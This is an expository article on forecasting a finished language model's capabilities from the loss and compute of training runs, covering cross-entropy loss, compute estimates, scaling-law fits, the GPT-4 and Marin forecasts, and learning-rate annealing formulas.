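# Forecasting a finished AI model's capabilities from the loss and compute of an unfinished training run

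## Loss, compute and the stages of a training run

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting it. A developer trains the network by feeding it an enormous body of text and gradually adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that it predicts the text better. During training, the developer can measure how much arithmetic the computers have done and how well the unfinished model predicts text. These two measurements change together in a fairly regular way, so the developer can use them to try to forecast how capable the finished model will be.

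Developers have made such forecasts for years, mostly to avoid wasting money on bad runs, but the forecasts have recently become a policy matter too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should compare their models by prediction score and build shared safety standards on it. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's own scores and a list of drawbacks. If limits on AI development are going to rest on prediction scores, it matters how much the scores reveal about what a model will be able to do, and in particular whether it will be dangerous.

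### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token receives a large penalty.

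The average penalty over a stretch of text is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token t after seeing the ones before it.

Suppose a passage begins "The kettle" and continues "was already warm", with each word counted as one token. The model assigns a probability of 1/2 to "was", 1/8 to "already" and 1/4 to "warm", each based on all the words before it. The three penalties are 0.693, 2.079 and 1.386, and the loss is their average, 1.386.

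Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss give the same information on different scales, so papers use either one. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural and in bits when they are base 2, so the loss in the example is 2 bits per token. Bits are a natural unit here because, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, a coding scheme that uses the model's probabilities can store each token in about as many bits as its base-2 penalty. The three words about the kettle therefore need 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits. A model with a lower loss compresses text better, and Pachocki describes the whole enterprise as training a compressor on a very large corpus.

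The loss never reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The kettle could have been cold. It is also easy to get a flattering loss by measuring it on text the model has already trained on and partly memorised, so developers keep some text out of training and measure on that. This is the held-out set. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study that established much of this field, reserved about 660 million tokens out of 22.9 billion. (Its first author is the same Jared Kaplan who now writes for Anthropic.)

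A loss is always a loss on some particular text, and the choice of text matters. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, pointed out that held-out sets usually lump many kinds of writing together, and built a benchmark that measures the fit to 546 domains. OpenAI's published figures come from a much narrower source: according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the AI evaluation group METR, the company used a fixed held-out set taken from its own codebase. A model could get better at that kind of text faster than at novels or chemistry papers. There is some reassurance in the finding of Kaplan and colleagues that loss on other kinds of text followed loss on the training kind, at a roughly constant distance. But their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they varied the models much more than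 the training data. (The way a developer cuts text into tokens changes the figure as well.)

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 as follows. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter about once per token and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4.

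For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the work a model does to relate each token to earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the passage. By the operation counts in the 2020 paper, the omission is around 6% for a network 12,000 units wide that reads passages of 8,000 tokens, and it is larger for very long documents. Such errors are tolerable because people compare compute in powers of ten. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones.

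The same compute can produce different models, which the formula does not show. A developer could use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters on a trillion tokens, and the two runs would end at different losses. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) states the developer's problem in its standard form, as choosing the N and D that minimize loss while keeping 6ND equal to the compute budget. Better data and better algorithms lower the loss further without extra compute. Compute measures a run's input, so the first measure of its result is the loss.

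### From random numbers to a finished model

Training starts with random parameters. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the computers calculate the model's loss on a batch of text, work out whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced that loss, and move every parameter slightly in that direction. They then repeat the process with the next batch. A standard run in the 2020 study took 250,000 of these steps with batches of about 524,000 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens in total.

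The size of each update to the model's parameters depends on the learning rate, which changes over the run according to a learning-rate schedule. Large updates move the parameters toward good values quickly but then keep overshooting them, so smaller updates are needed for the parameters to settle. Kaplan and colleagues raised the rate steadily over the first 3,000 updates, then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. During the run, the developer saves complete copies of the model, called checkpoints, which serve as backups if hardware fails and can be tested like any other model.

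Late in pretraining, many developers lower the learning rate toward its minimum and, at about the same time, shift the mixture of text toward the material they value most, such as mathematics, code and carefully selected documents. The loss often falls quickly at this point because the parameters are settling. The new mixture also affects the loss, and how closely the held-out set resembles it determines the size and even the direction of that effect. This stage produces the base model, whose loss on the held-out set is the pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

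A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. The training that gets it to do so is called post-training. It begins with fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and this still yields a loss, but the text is so different that the loss cannot usefully be compared with the pretraining loss.

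The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. A task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass its tests. Updates make the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. Success rates are now the figures to watch. Compute still accumulates, but 6ND no longer counts it correctly, because the model has to generate attempts (at about 2N operations per token) before it can be trained on them, and some attempts produce no learning.

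According to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, or harness, lets it apply the knowledge. This division is a useful simplification, and it shows where pretraining loss stops being informative. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on RL at all. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, argues that a metric covering only pretraining is "missing at least half the picture".

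| Stage | What the developer can measure | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss at every step, held-out loss at intervals, compute so far, tests of checkpoints | Nothing while the run lasts |
| Late data change and falling learning rate | The same, plus the base model's final loss | Rarely, the final loss, after the fact |
| Fine-tuning | Loss on the examples, early benchmark scores | Nothing |
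| Reinforcement learning | Success rates on training tasks, compute spent, benchmark scores | Benchmark scores at release |

OpenAI had published losses before, including those in the 2020 study, most of whose authors worked there. In November 2026 it first released a series that followed its main models from one generation to the next. Pachocki wrote that the decision took some thought, because the figures give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. The two companies released one loss for each model in their histories, with no record of how the loss fell within a run. For compute, outsiders depend heavily on estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, lists training compute for released models and rates its confidence in each figure.

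A few outsiders get more access. In 2026, METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since described a more permanent arrangement, in which evaluators from several organisations would be embedded at the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An embedded evaluator could in principle watch a loss curve as it develops, while a regulator without that access has to rely on what the company reports.

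### Three links from a run to a hazard

A forecaster has to make three inferences to judge from an unfinished training run how dangerous the finished model will be, and each inference relies on a different kind of evidence.

1. **From run data to final loss.** Given the compute spent and the loss so far, what will the loss be when pretraining ends?
2. **From final loss to general capability.** Given that loss, how well will the finished model do on tasks people care about?
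3. **From general capability to hazard.** Given that level of general ability, will the model be able to do specific harmful things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or carrying out AI research on its own?

Any single benchmark is too narrow to measure general capability, and good models soon reach the top of it. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, that adds its own tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's version, traces the method to item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The method places models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, and a model's expected score on a benchmark rises as its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by more. This makes it possible to compare two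 models that have taken different sets of tests, just as an examiner can compare pupils who sat different papers with some questions in common. The units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 10% more capable than one that scores 136.

Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to a finished model's capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted this difference. However, the pair was chosen to make a point, so it can't establish how large such gaps usually are.

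Errors accumulate along the chain, and some simple algebra gives a feel for how. Let σ₁ be the typical error in the forecast of final loss, b the number of index points that go with one unit of loss, and σ₂ the typical spread in capability among models with the same loss. If the two errors are independent, the error in the capability forecast is

√((b × σ₁)² + σ₂²)

In an invented example, the loss error is 0.02, each unit of loss corresponds to 100 index points, and the spread is 10 points. The loss error contributes 2 points, so the total error is √(4 + 100), or about 10.2. Eliminating the loss error would only reduce the total to 10. A more precise loss forecast would therefore gain the forecaster almost nothing, while knowing what post-training the developer has planned would help a great deal. Forecasting hazard from the index score adds further spread, because two models with the same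 score can differ in what they know about virology or how well they find flaws in software.

The errors will also not always be independent. Suppose a developer shifts its training mixture heavily toward code, and the loss it measures on code drops. Anyone who converts that loss into general capability using older models, trained on a different mixture, is likely to overestimate general capability. If they then use that estimate to judge the risk in biology, the same error will affect that judgment.

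### Forecasts before a run and during it

A developer can make the forecast before training starts or while it is under way, and the evidence is different in each case.

Before a training run starts, the developer has only a plan that sets the number of parameters, the number of tokens, the data mixture and the training schedule. The developer can calculate the compute from the plan by multiplication. To predict the loss, the developer trains a series of much smaller models by the same recipe, fits a formula called a scaling law to their results, and extrapolates it to the planned size. The main risks are that the formula does not hold at that size or that the large run departs from the plan.

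Once the run has begun, the developer can forecast from its actual loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that they could roughly predict the loss after much longer training by extending the early part of a training curve. Such a forecast can reflect problems that the plan did not anticipate, such as a fault in the data. The developer can also test checkpoints directly, which gives some evidence about capability without inferring it from the loss. But a checkpoint from the middle of a run is a poor stand-in for a finished model trained with the same compute, because its learning rate is still high, its parameters have not settled, and it has not been through RL.

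Even a forecast made mid-run requires knowing how much training the developer has planned. A regulator might learn that a run has used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and reached a certain loss. The model could be the 100-billion-parameter one from the earlier example, a tenth of the way through its 10 trillion tokens, or one of the same size that is about to finish training because its developer planned to stop at one trillion tokens.

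## Forecasting final loss from smaller models

A developer knows how long its own training run is planned to last, so it can forecast the final loss before training starts. It does this by fitting a curve to the losses of a series of smaller models of increasing size, known as a ladder, and extending the curve to the large run. These forecasts test the first step in forecasting capabilities, from run data to final loss, although the forecaster needs to know only the large run's plan.

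### A power law with a constant

The usual curve is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers that the developer estimates from the small runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss.

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the first term by 10^b. With b = −0.15 that factor is about 0.71, so ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above c, and the next factor of ten removes 29% of what remains. Subtracting c and taking logarithms gives

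log(L − c) = log a + b log C

which is the equation of a straight line. Straight lines are easy to extend, and that is most of the method's appeal. But the points only fall on a straight line if the forecaster subtracts the right constant, and nobody can measure c directly. It has to come out of the same fit as a and b.

The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues used power laws without a constant. Taken literally, those laws imply that loss falls toward zero given enough compute, which can't be right for text that is partly unpredictable. Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI added the constant later that year. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in a study that researchers usually call by the name of its model, Chinchilla, separated the effects of model size and data:

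L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. If a developer always trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb since that study, then C ≈ 6N × 20N = 120N², and the second and third terms become powers of C. When α and β are about equal, the formula reduces to L(C) = aC^b + c with b ≈ −α/2.

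The two teams ran similar experiments but got different curves, so they disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured training very large models and stopping early, while Hoffmann and colleagues favoured training smaller models on more text. Later researchers have attributed the disagreement to details such as the learning-rate schedule and the range of model sizes.

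### What an unknown constant does to a forecast

Suppose a developer trains two models by the same recipe. One uses 10²¹ FLOP and finishes at a loss of 2.50, and the other uses 10²³ FLOP and finishes at 2.10. The developer wants to know the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. Two results are not enough to determine three unknowns, so the developer has to assume a value for c.

If c is 1.70, the smaller model's final loss was 0.80 above c and the larger model's was 0.40 above it. The hundredfold increase in compute halved the excess, so another hundredfold increase would halve it again to 0.20, giving a forecast of 1.90. If c is 1.60, the two excesses are 0.90 and 0.50. Each hundredfold increase then leaves five ninths of the excess, so the next excess is 0.28 and the forecast is about 1.88. Both curves fit the two results exactly.

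| Compute (FLOP) | Loss if c = 1.70 | Loss if c = 1.60 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.300 | 3.220 | 0.080 |
| 10²¹ | 2.500 | 2.500 | 0 |
| 10²² | 2.266 | 2.271 | 0.005 |
| 10²³ | 2.100 | 2.100 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.900 | 1.878 | 0.022 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.800 | 1.754 | 0.046 |
| No limit | 1.700 | 1.600 | 0.100 |

An error of 0.10 in the constant c changes the forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP by only about 0.02, so forecasts over moderate distances can be good even when c is uncertain. The forecast error roughly doubles at 10²⁷ FLOP and approaches 0.10 as compute increases further.

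The same uncertainty is much larger in terms of compute. To reach a loss of 1.80, the developer needs 10²⁷ FLOP on one curve and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ on the other, roughly an eighth as much. A loss of 1.65 is attainable only on the second curve. Both curves are nearly flat by this point, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A developer can therefore forecast the loss at a given budget fairly well but still forecast the budget needed for a given loss poorly.

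Training a third model may not help much in choosing between the curves. At 10²² FLOP they differ by 0.005, which could be less than the ordinary variation between runs with different random starts. At 10¹⁹ they differ by 0.08, which is easy to detect, but a model that small may not follow the formula. As compute approaches zero, the formula's loss grows without limit, whereas a real model's loss levels off at that of a model that has learned nothing. In practice, developers train many models over a wide range of sizes, sometimes repeating a size with different random starts.

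### Fitting the curve

Even many runs can leave the irreducible loss, c, uncertain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The fits extrapolated successfully across one order of magnitude but diverged further out, because their estimates of c varied so much from sample to sample. A ranking of two training recipes by losses extrapolated that far therefore depends mostly on two unreliable estimates of c.

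An error in c also affects the estimates of a and b. In the example, lowering c from 1.70 to 1.60 changes b from −0.15 to −0.13. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that, in general, the effect of uncertainty in the exponent b grows with the logarithm of the forecast's distance from the small runs, and that estimating the constant c adds uncertainty that is correlated with the uncertainty in a and b.

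The standard procedure for fitting the five numbers E, A, B, α and β is the third of three that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. For each run, it subtracts the logarithm of the actual loss from the logarithm of the predicted loss. It converts this error into a penalty with the Huber function, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that one bad run cannot dominate the fit. It then adjusts the five numbers to minimize the average penalty. Because this search can settle on a mediocre solution, the original procedure starts it from 4,500 different guesses and keeps the best result.

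In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and tried to repeat this fit. The published formula did not match the data. The original search for the best fit had stopped too early, and rounding in the published numbers biased the predictions further. The published uncertainty intervals were also implausibly narrow. They would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. A corrected fit agreed with the original study's other two methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in one of those methods, which fits parabolas to models trained with equal compute. However, developers use that method mainly to choose a model's size.

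Even with the errors fixed, curves that fit the same runs about equally well can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published ladders of real training runs, then searched for other curves that fit each ladder at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the ladder, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Part of this spread came from poor searching, since the standard fits missed the best possible penalty by between 2% and 180%. But on artificial data, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

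These factors correspond to small differences in loss. On the c = 1.70 curve above, multiplying compute by 14 from 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.07, and multiplying it by 146 lowers it by 0.11. That is a few percent of the loss, and it is the gap between the most extreme curves, not the typical error. A developer that announces a single number has in effect picked one of the curves that fit well. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of such curves, and they provide an algorithm that provably bounds it.

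### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts from smaller models are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error was not feasible, so the company built training methods that behaved predictably across sizes. It trained small models by the same methodology, fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses and predicted the loss GPT-4 would finish with. The small models had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. (OpenAI's wording, "at most 10,000x less compute", is ambiguous, but this is the natural reading.)

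OpenAI measured loss on text from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training set. It used the same kind of held-out set for the losses it published in November 2026. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", but gave no figure for the error. Readers have to judge the error from a plot, where GPT-4 sits on the fitted line at a little over one bit per word. The plot sets GPT-4's compute to 1, and OpenAI withheld the real amount along with the model's size and data, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

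OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, "without use of any partial results". It is evidence that a large model's final loss can be predicted from small finished models, but it doesn't show whether that loss can be predicted from a half-trained model's loss curve.

OpenAI also tried to forecast a more meaningful score. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each, and automatic tests check it. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI found that, over a set P of problems, the pass rates approximately followed

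−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

where E_P means the average over the problems in P, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as it fails more often. This is a power law with no irreducible term, so it implies that pass rates approach 100% with enough compute. To take invented numbers, suppose the left side is 2.0 for one model and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean) then goes from 14% to 37% to 61%.

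The small models used for this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted. They were almost as good for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

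This result is impressive, and it goes beyond the first link to predict a score on a task people care about. But the restriction on the problems is serious. A pass rate near zero is very hard to estimate, so the company limited the formula to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore forecasts how much better a large model will be at problems small models can already solve occasionally. It gives no forecast for problems that none of the small models solved, which are the ones where a new model would show an ability its predecessors lacked.

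OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that failed, on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The task asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities remained hard to predict, even though it could forecast GPT-4's loss.

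### Forecasts since GPT-4

In the same report OpenAI said it planned to register predictions across various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped that others would do likewise. Leading developers have published little since then that would let outsiders score their forecasts. The discussion of GPT-4.5 that Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarizes confirms that loss on held-out internal code had become a core measure, but sets no predicted loss beside the one the model reached. The 13 losses that, by Cotra and Denain's count, OpenAI released in November 2026 are outcomes, so they cannot show how well the company had predicted them. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which at least suggests that Anthropic finds such forecasts useful. (Forecasts of benchmark scores,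 for Llama 3 and other models, mostly concern the second link.)

The best public test comes from Marin, a project that develops language models openly. Its Delphi suite contains models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. According to the page for one of those models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the predicted value. At a loss of 1.90, that is an error of about 0.004, several times smaller than the gap that an uncertain constant caused in the worked example.

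This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's in that the team stated the error and released the checkpoints, the data sources and the code for the recipe. However, the extrapolation was shorter, and 10²³ FLOP is far less compute than the largest commercial runs use.

Marin later trained a model of a different design, with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gave a forecast of 2.252, and the finished model had a lower loss, meaning it predicted text better than expected. That is good news for a developer, but more worrying for a regulator than an error in the other direction.

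### When the forecast can be trusted

All of these successes depended on the large run resembling the small ones. The large run needs data from the same mixture, and enough of it. If a developer runs short of fresh text and repeats what it has, a curve fitted to models that saw each document once will tend to predict too low a loss. According to Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team already considered data, more than compute, the main constraint.

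The same recipe can use different settings for models of different sizes. A learning rate that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one, so the recipe needs a rule for changing it. One part of Marin's rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, that factor is about 0.19. The forecast depends on the rule still giving good settings at a size where nobody has checked them.

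Badly tuned small models can also spoil a forecast. Suppose the 10²¹ FLOP model in the worked example reached 2.50 only because its learning rate was too high, and would have reached 2.45 if well tuned. With c at 1.70, the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP should have been 1.91, not 1.90, because the bad run made compute look more effective than it was. If the developer instead tunes the large model badly, its final loss will be above the curve. Software faults can have the same effect. Weights & Biases describes a rare bug in GPT-4.5's training that silently produced incorrect calculations and took a long time to find. Forecasts are useful to developers partly because a loss that misses the prediction gives them a reason to inspect the run.

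A developer can test a curve before relying on it for a large run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends holding some budgets out of the fit, or fitting the smaller runs and then testing the prediction on a larger one. In the worked example, the test might be a trial run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the planned budget. The two curves predict losses of 1.983 and 1.973 for that run, a difference of only 0.01, so the trial could reveal a seriously wrong recipe but would be unlikely to determine the constant.

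## Extrapolating the curves of an unfinished run

OpenAI forecast the final loss of GPT-4 without using any results from its training run. Once a run is under way, its developer can also estimate the final loss by extending the loss curve to the planned end of training. But the loss partway through a run is misleadingly high, and a forecaster who doesn't allow for this will underestimate the finished model.

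### Why the loss drops at the end

A checkpoint from halfway through a run has a higher loss than a finished model of the same size trained on as many tokens, because its parameters have not yet settled. Each update relies on one batch of text, which gives only a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and a high learning rate magnifies the noise. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, derive the approximation

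L ≈ F + ¼ηV

where F is the loss the model would have without the noise, η is the learning rate and V measures how noisy the updates are. When the developer lowers η, the second term shrinks, so the loss falls quickly even if F hardly changes.

The table below compares two runs of the same model. The losses come from a formula that Tissue, Wang and Wang fitted to real runs of a 594-million-parameter model in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024). "Annealing" means lowering the learning rate. Both runs hold the learning rate at its peak for the first 80% of their steps, then lower it in a straight line to zero.

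| Step | Loss, 20,000-step run | Loss, 40,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.921 | 2.921 |
| 16,000 | 2.854 (rate starts to fall) | 2.854 |
| 18,000 | 2.820 | 2.840 |
| 20,000 | 2.778 (end) | 2.828 |
| 32,000 | – | 2.783 (rate starts to fall) |
| 36,000 | – | 2.744 |
| 40,000 | – | 2.701 (end) |

At step 20,000 both models have used the same compute, but the finished one is ahead by 0.050. The longer run is still behind at step 32,000, after 60% more training. Its learning rate then falls, and it improves more in the last 8,000 steps than in the previous 12,000.

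A forecaster who extended the flat-rate part of the longer run to step 40,000 would predict a loss of 2.765, which is 0.064 too high. That is about three times the error from an uncertain irreducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier worked example.

Ordinary scaling laws don't solve the problem. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues describes runs that completed their learning rate schedule, and that it fits badly when a run stops partway through it. Other common schedules have a milder form of the same problem. For example, on a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate halfway through is still half its peak.

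### Formulas that include the learning rate

Tissue and colleagues built their formula in three stages. They started with a constant learning rate, where every step can count as the end of a shorter run, so the loss follows a power law in the number of steps. Next, because steps at a low learning rate move the parameters less, they replaced the number of steps with the sum of the learning rates so far. Finally, they added a term for the extra drop in loss that comes from lowering the rate.

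To find the shape of that last term, they lowered the learning rate over periods of 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again. The loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned upward, and the delay was longer when the rate had fallen more steeply. The formula therefore spreads the effect of each reduction over later steps:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ = Σᵢ ηᵢ

S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × λ^(i−k)

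Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, the sums over i run from step 1 to step s, and the sum over k runs from 1 to i. L₀, A, α and C are fitted constants. The factor λ, which Tissue and colleagues set to 0.999, makes each reduction in the learning rate count slightly less at every later step. Over many steps, each reduction contributes a total of about 1,000 times its size to S₂.

For the model in the table, the fit gave L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. The peak learning rate was 0.0002, so lowering it to zero can raise S₂ to at most 0.2 and reduce the loss by at most 0.082. In the 40,000-step run, the learning rate falls over 8,000 steps and the S₂ term reduces the loss by 0.072.

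To test the formula, Tissue and colleagues fitted it to two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, including one that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 at these losses. They also fitted 30,000-step runs and predicted the loss curve of a 350,000-step run, including the drop at the end. That run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula also fit the published loss curve of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, but that run had already finished, so the fit shows only that the formula can describe a large run.

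S₂ stays at zero until the learning rate falls, so the loss curve before then contains no information about C, which determines the size of the final drop. The developer has to get C from somewhere else. One option is to copy a checkpoint and lower the learning rate on the copy while the main run continues. In the example, a side run of 4,000 steps from step 16,000 would produce the finished 20,000-step model.

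A forecaster can also take C from a smaller model, but the drop in loss can depend on model size. Tissue and colleagues found that it grew with the number of parameters and added a factor N^γ to the last term to account for this. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses the same annealing term for models that process both images and text. In those models, the drop grew with size for ordinary text but not for image captions, so a forecaster would need separate corrections for different kinds of text.

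Luo and colleagues disagreed with Tissue and colleagues about how the extra drop develops. They trained a model for 8,000 steps, cut its learning rate abruptly from 0.0003 to 0.00009, and compared it with a run that had kept the higher rate. For a fair comparison they matched points where the two runs had the same sum of learning rates. The extra drop grew to about 0.09 and then levelled off. Tissue's formula implies that it levels off exponentially, but the measurements were closer to a power law. Their own formula, the multi-power law, is

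L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B × Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × [1 − (C × ηₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ + 1)^(−β)]

S_W is the sum of the learning rates during the initial warm-up, when the rate is still rising, and Sₖ is the sum from step k to the current step t. Each reduction in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by B times the size of the reduction. The bracket gives the share of that effect that has occurred by step t, and it grows only while the learning rate stays meaningfully above zero. By contrast, Tissue et al. acknowledge that their formula lets the loss keep falling for a while even when the rate is almost zero. The drawback of the newer formula is that it has seven numbers to fit instead of four.

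Luo and colleagues fitted both formulas to three runs of up to 24,000 steps, then used them to predict the loss under other learning-rate schedules, including runs of 72,000 steps. The multi-power law had the smaller error at every model size.

| Parameters | Mean error, Tissue and colleagues' formula | Mean error, multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
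| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The losses of three runs that differed only in their random starts varied by about 0.001, so there is little room to improve on either formula. The multi-power law also worked on a billion-parameter model. It was less accurate for very long runs and for high peak learning rates, which Luo and colleagues attribute to simplifications in its derivation.

They then used the formula to search for a better learning-rate schedule. The schedule they found reached a final loss more than 0.02 lower than a cosine schedule did with the same model, data and number of steps. The schedule alone can therefore change the final loss by that much, which matters to an outsider who knows a run's compute but not its schedule.

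These results are very good, but they come from small models and a favourable setup. Both teams predicted long runs from complete shorter runs of the same model on the same mixture of text. A frontier developer would not want to train its largest model several times to fit a formula. It could instead use the part of the real run where the learning rate is constant, along with a side run in which the learning rate falls, but neither team tested this at the size of a frontier model.

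### Loss curves that coincide

Small models could stand in for the missing pilot runs if large models' loss curves had the same shape as theirs. Qiu and colleagues found that this can happen to a surprising degree. They rescaled each curve as

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

where x is the fraction of the run completed, L(1) is the final loss and L₀ is the estimated irreducible loss. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. They trained models with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on generated images and on records of chess games, choosing the length of each run to give the lowest loss for its compute. The rescaled curves for different sizes nearly coincided, which the researchers call collapse. When the learning rate fell to zero, the curves of different sizes differed by less than repeated runs of a single size, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

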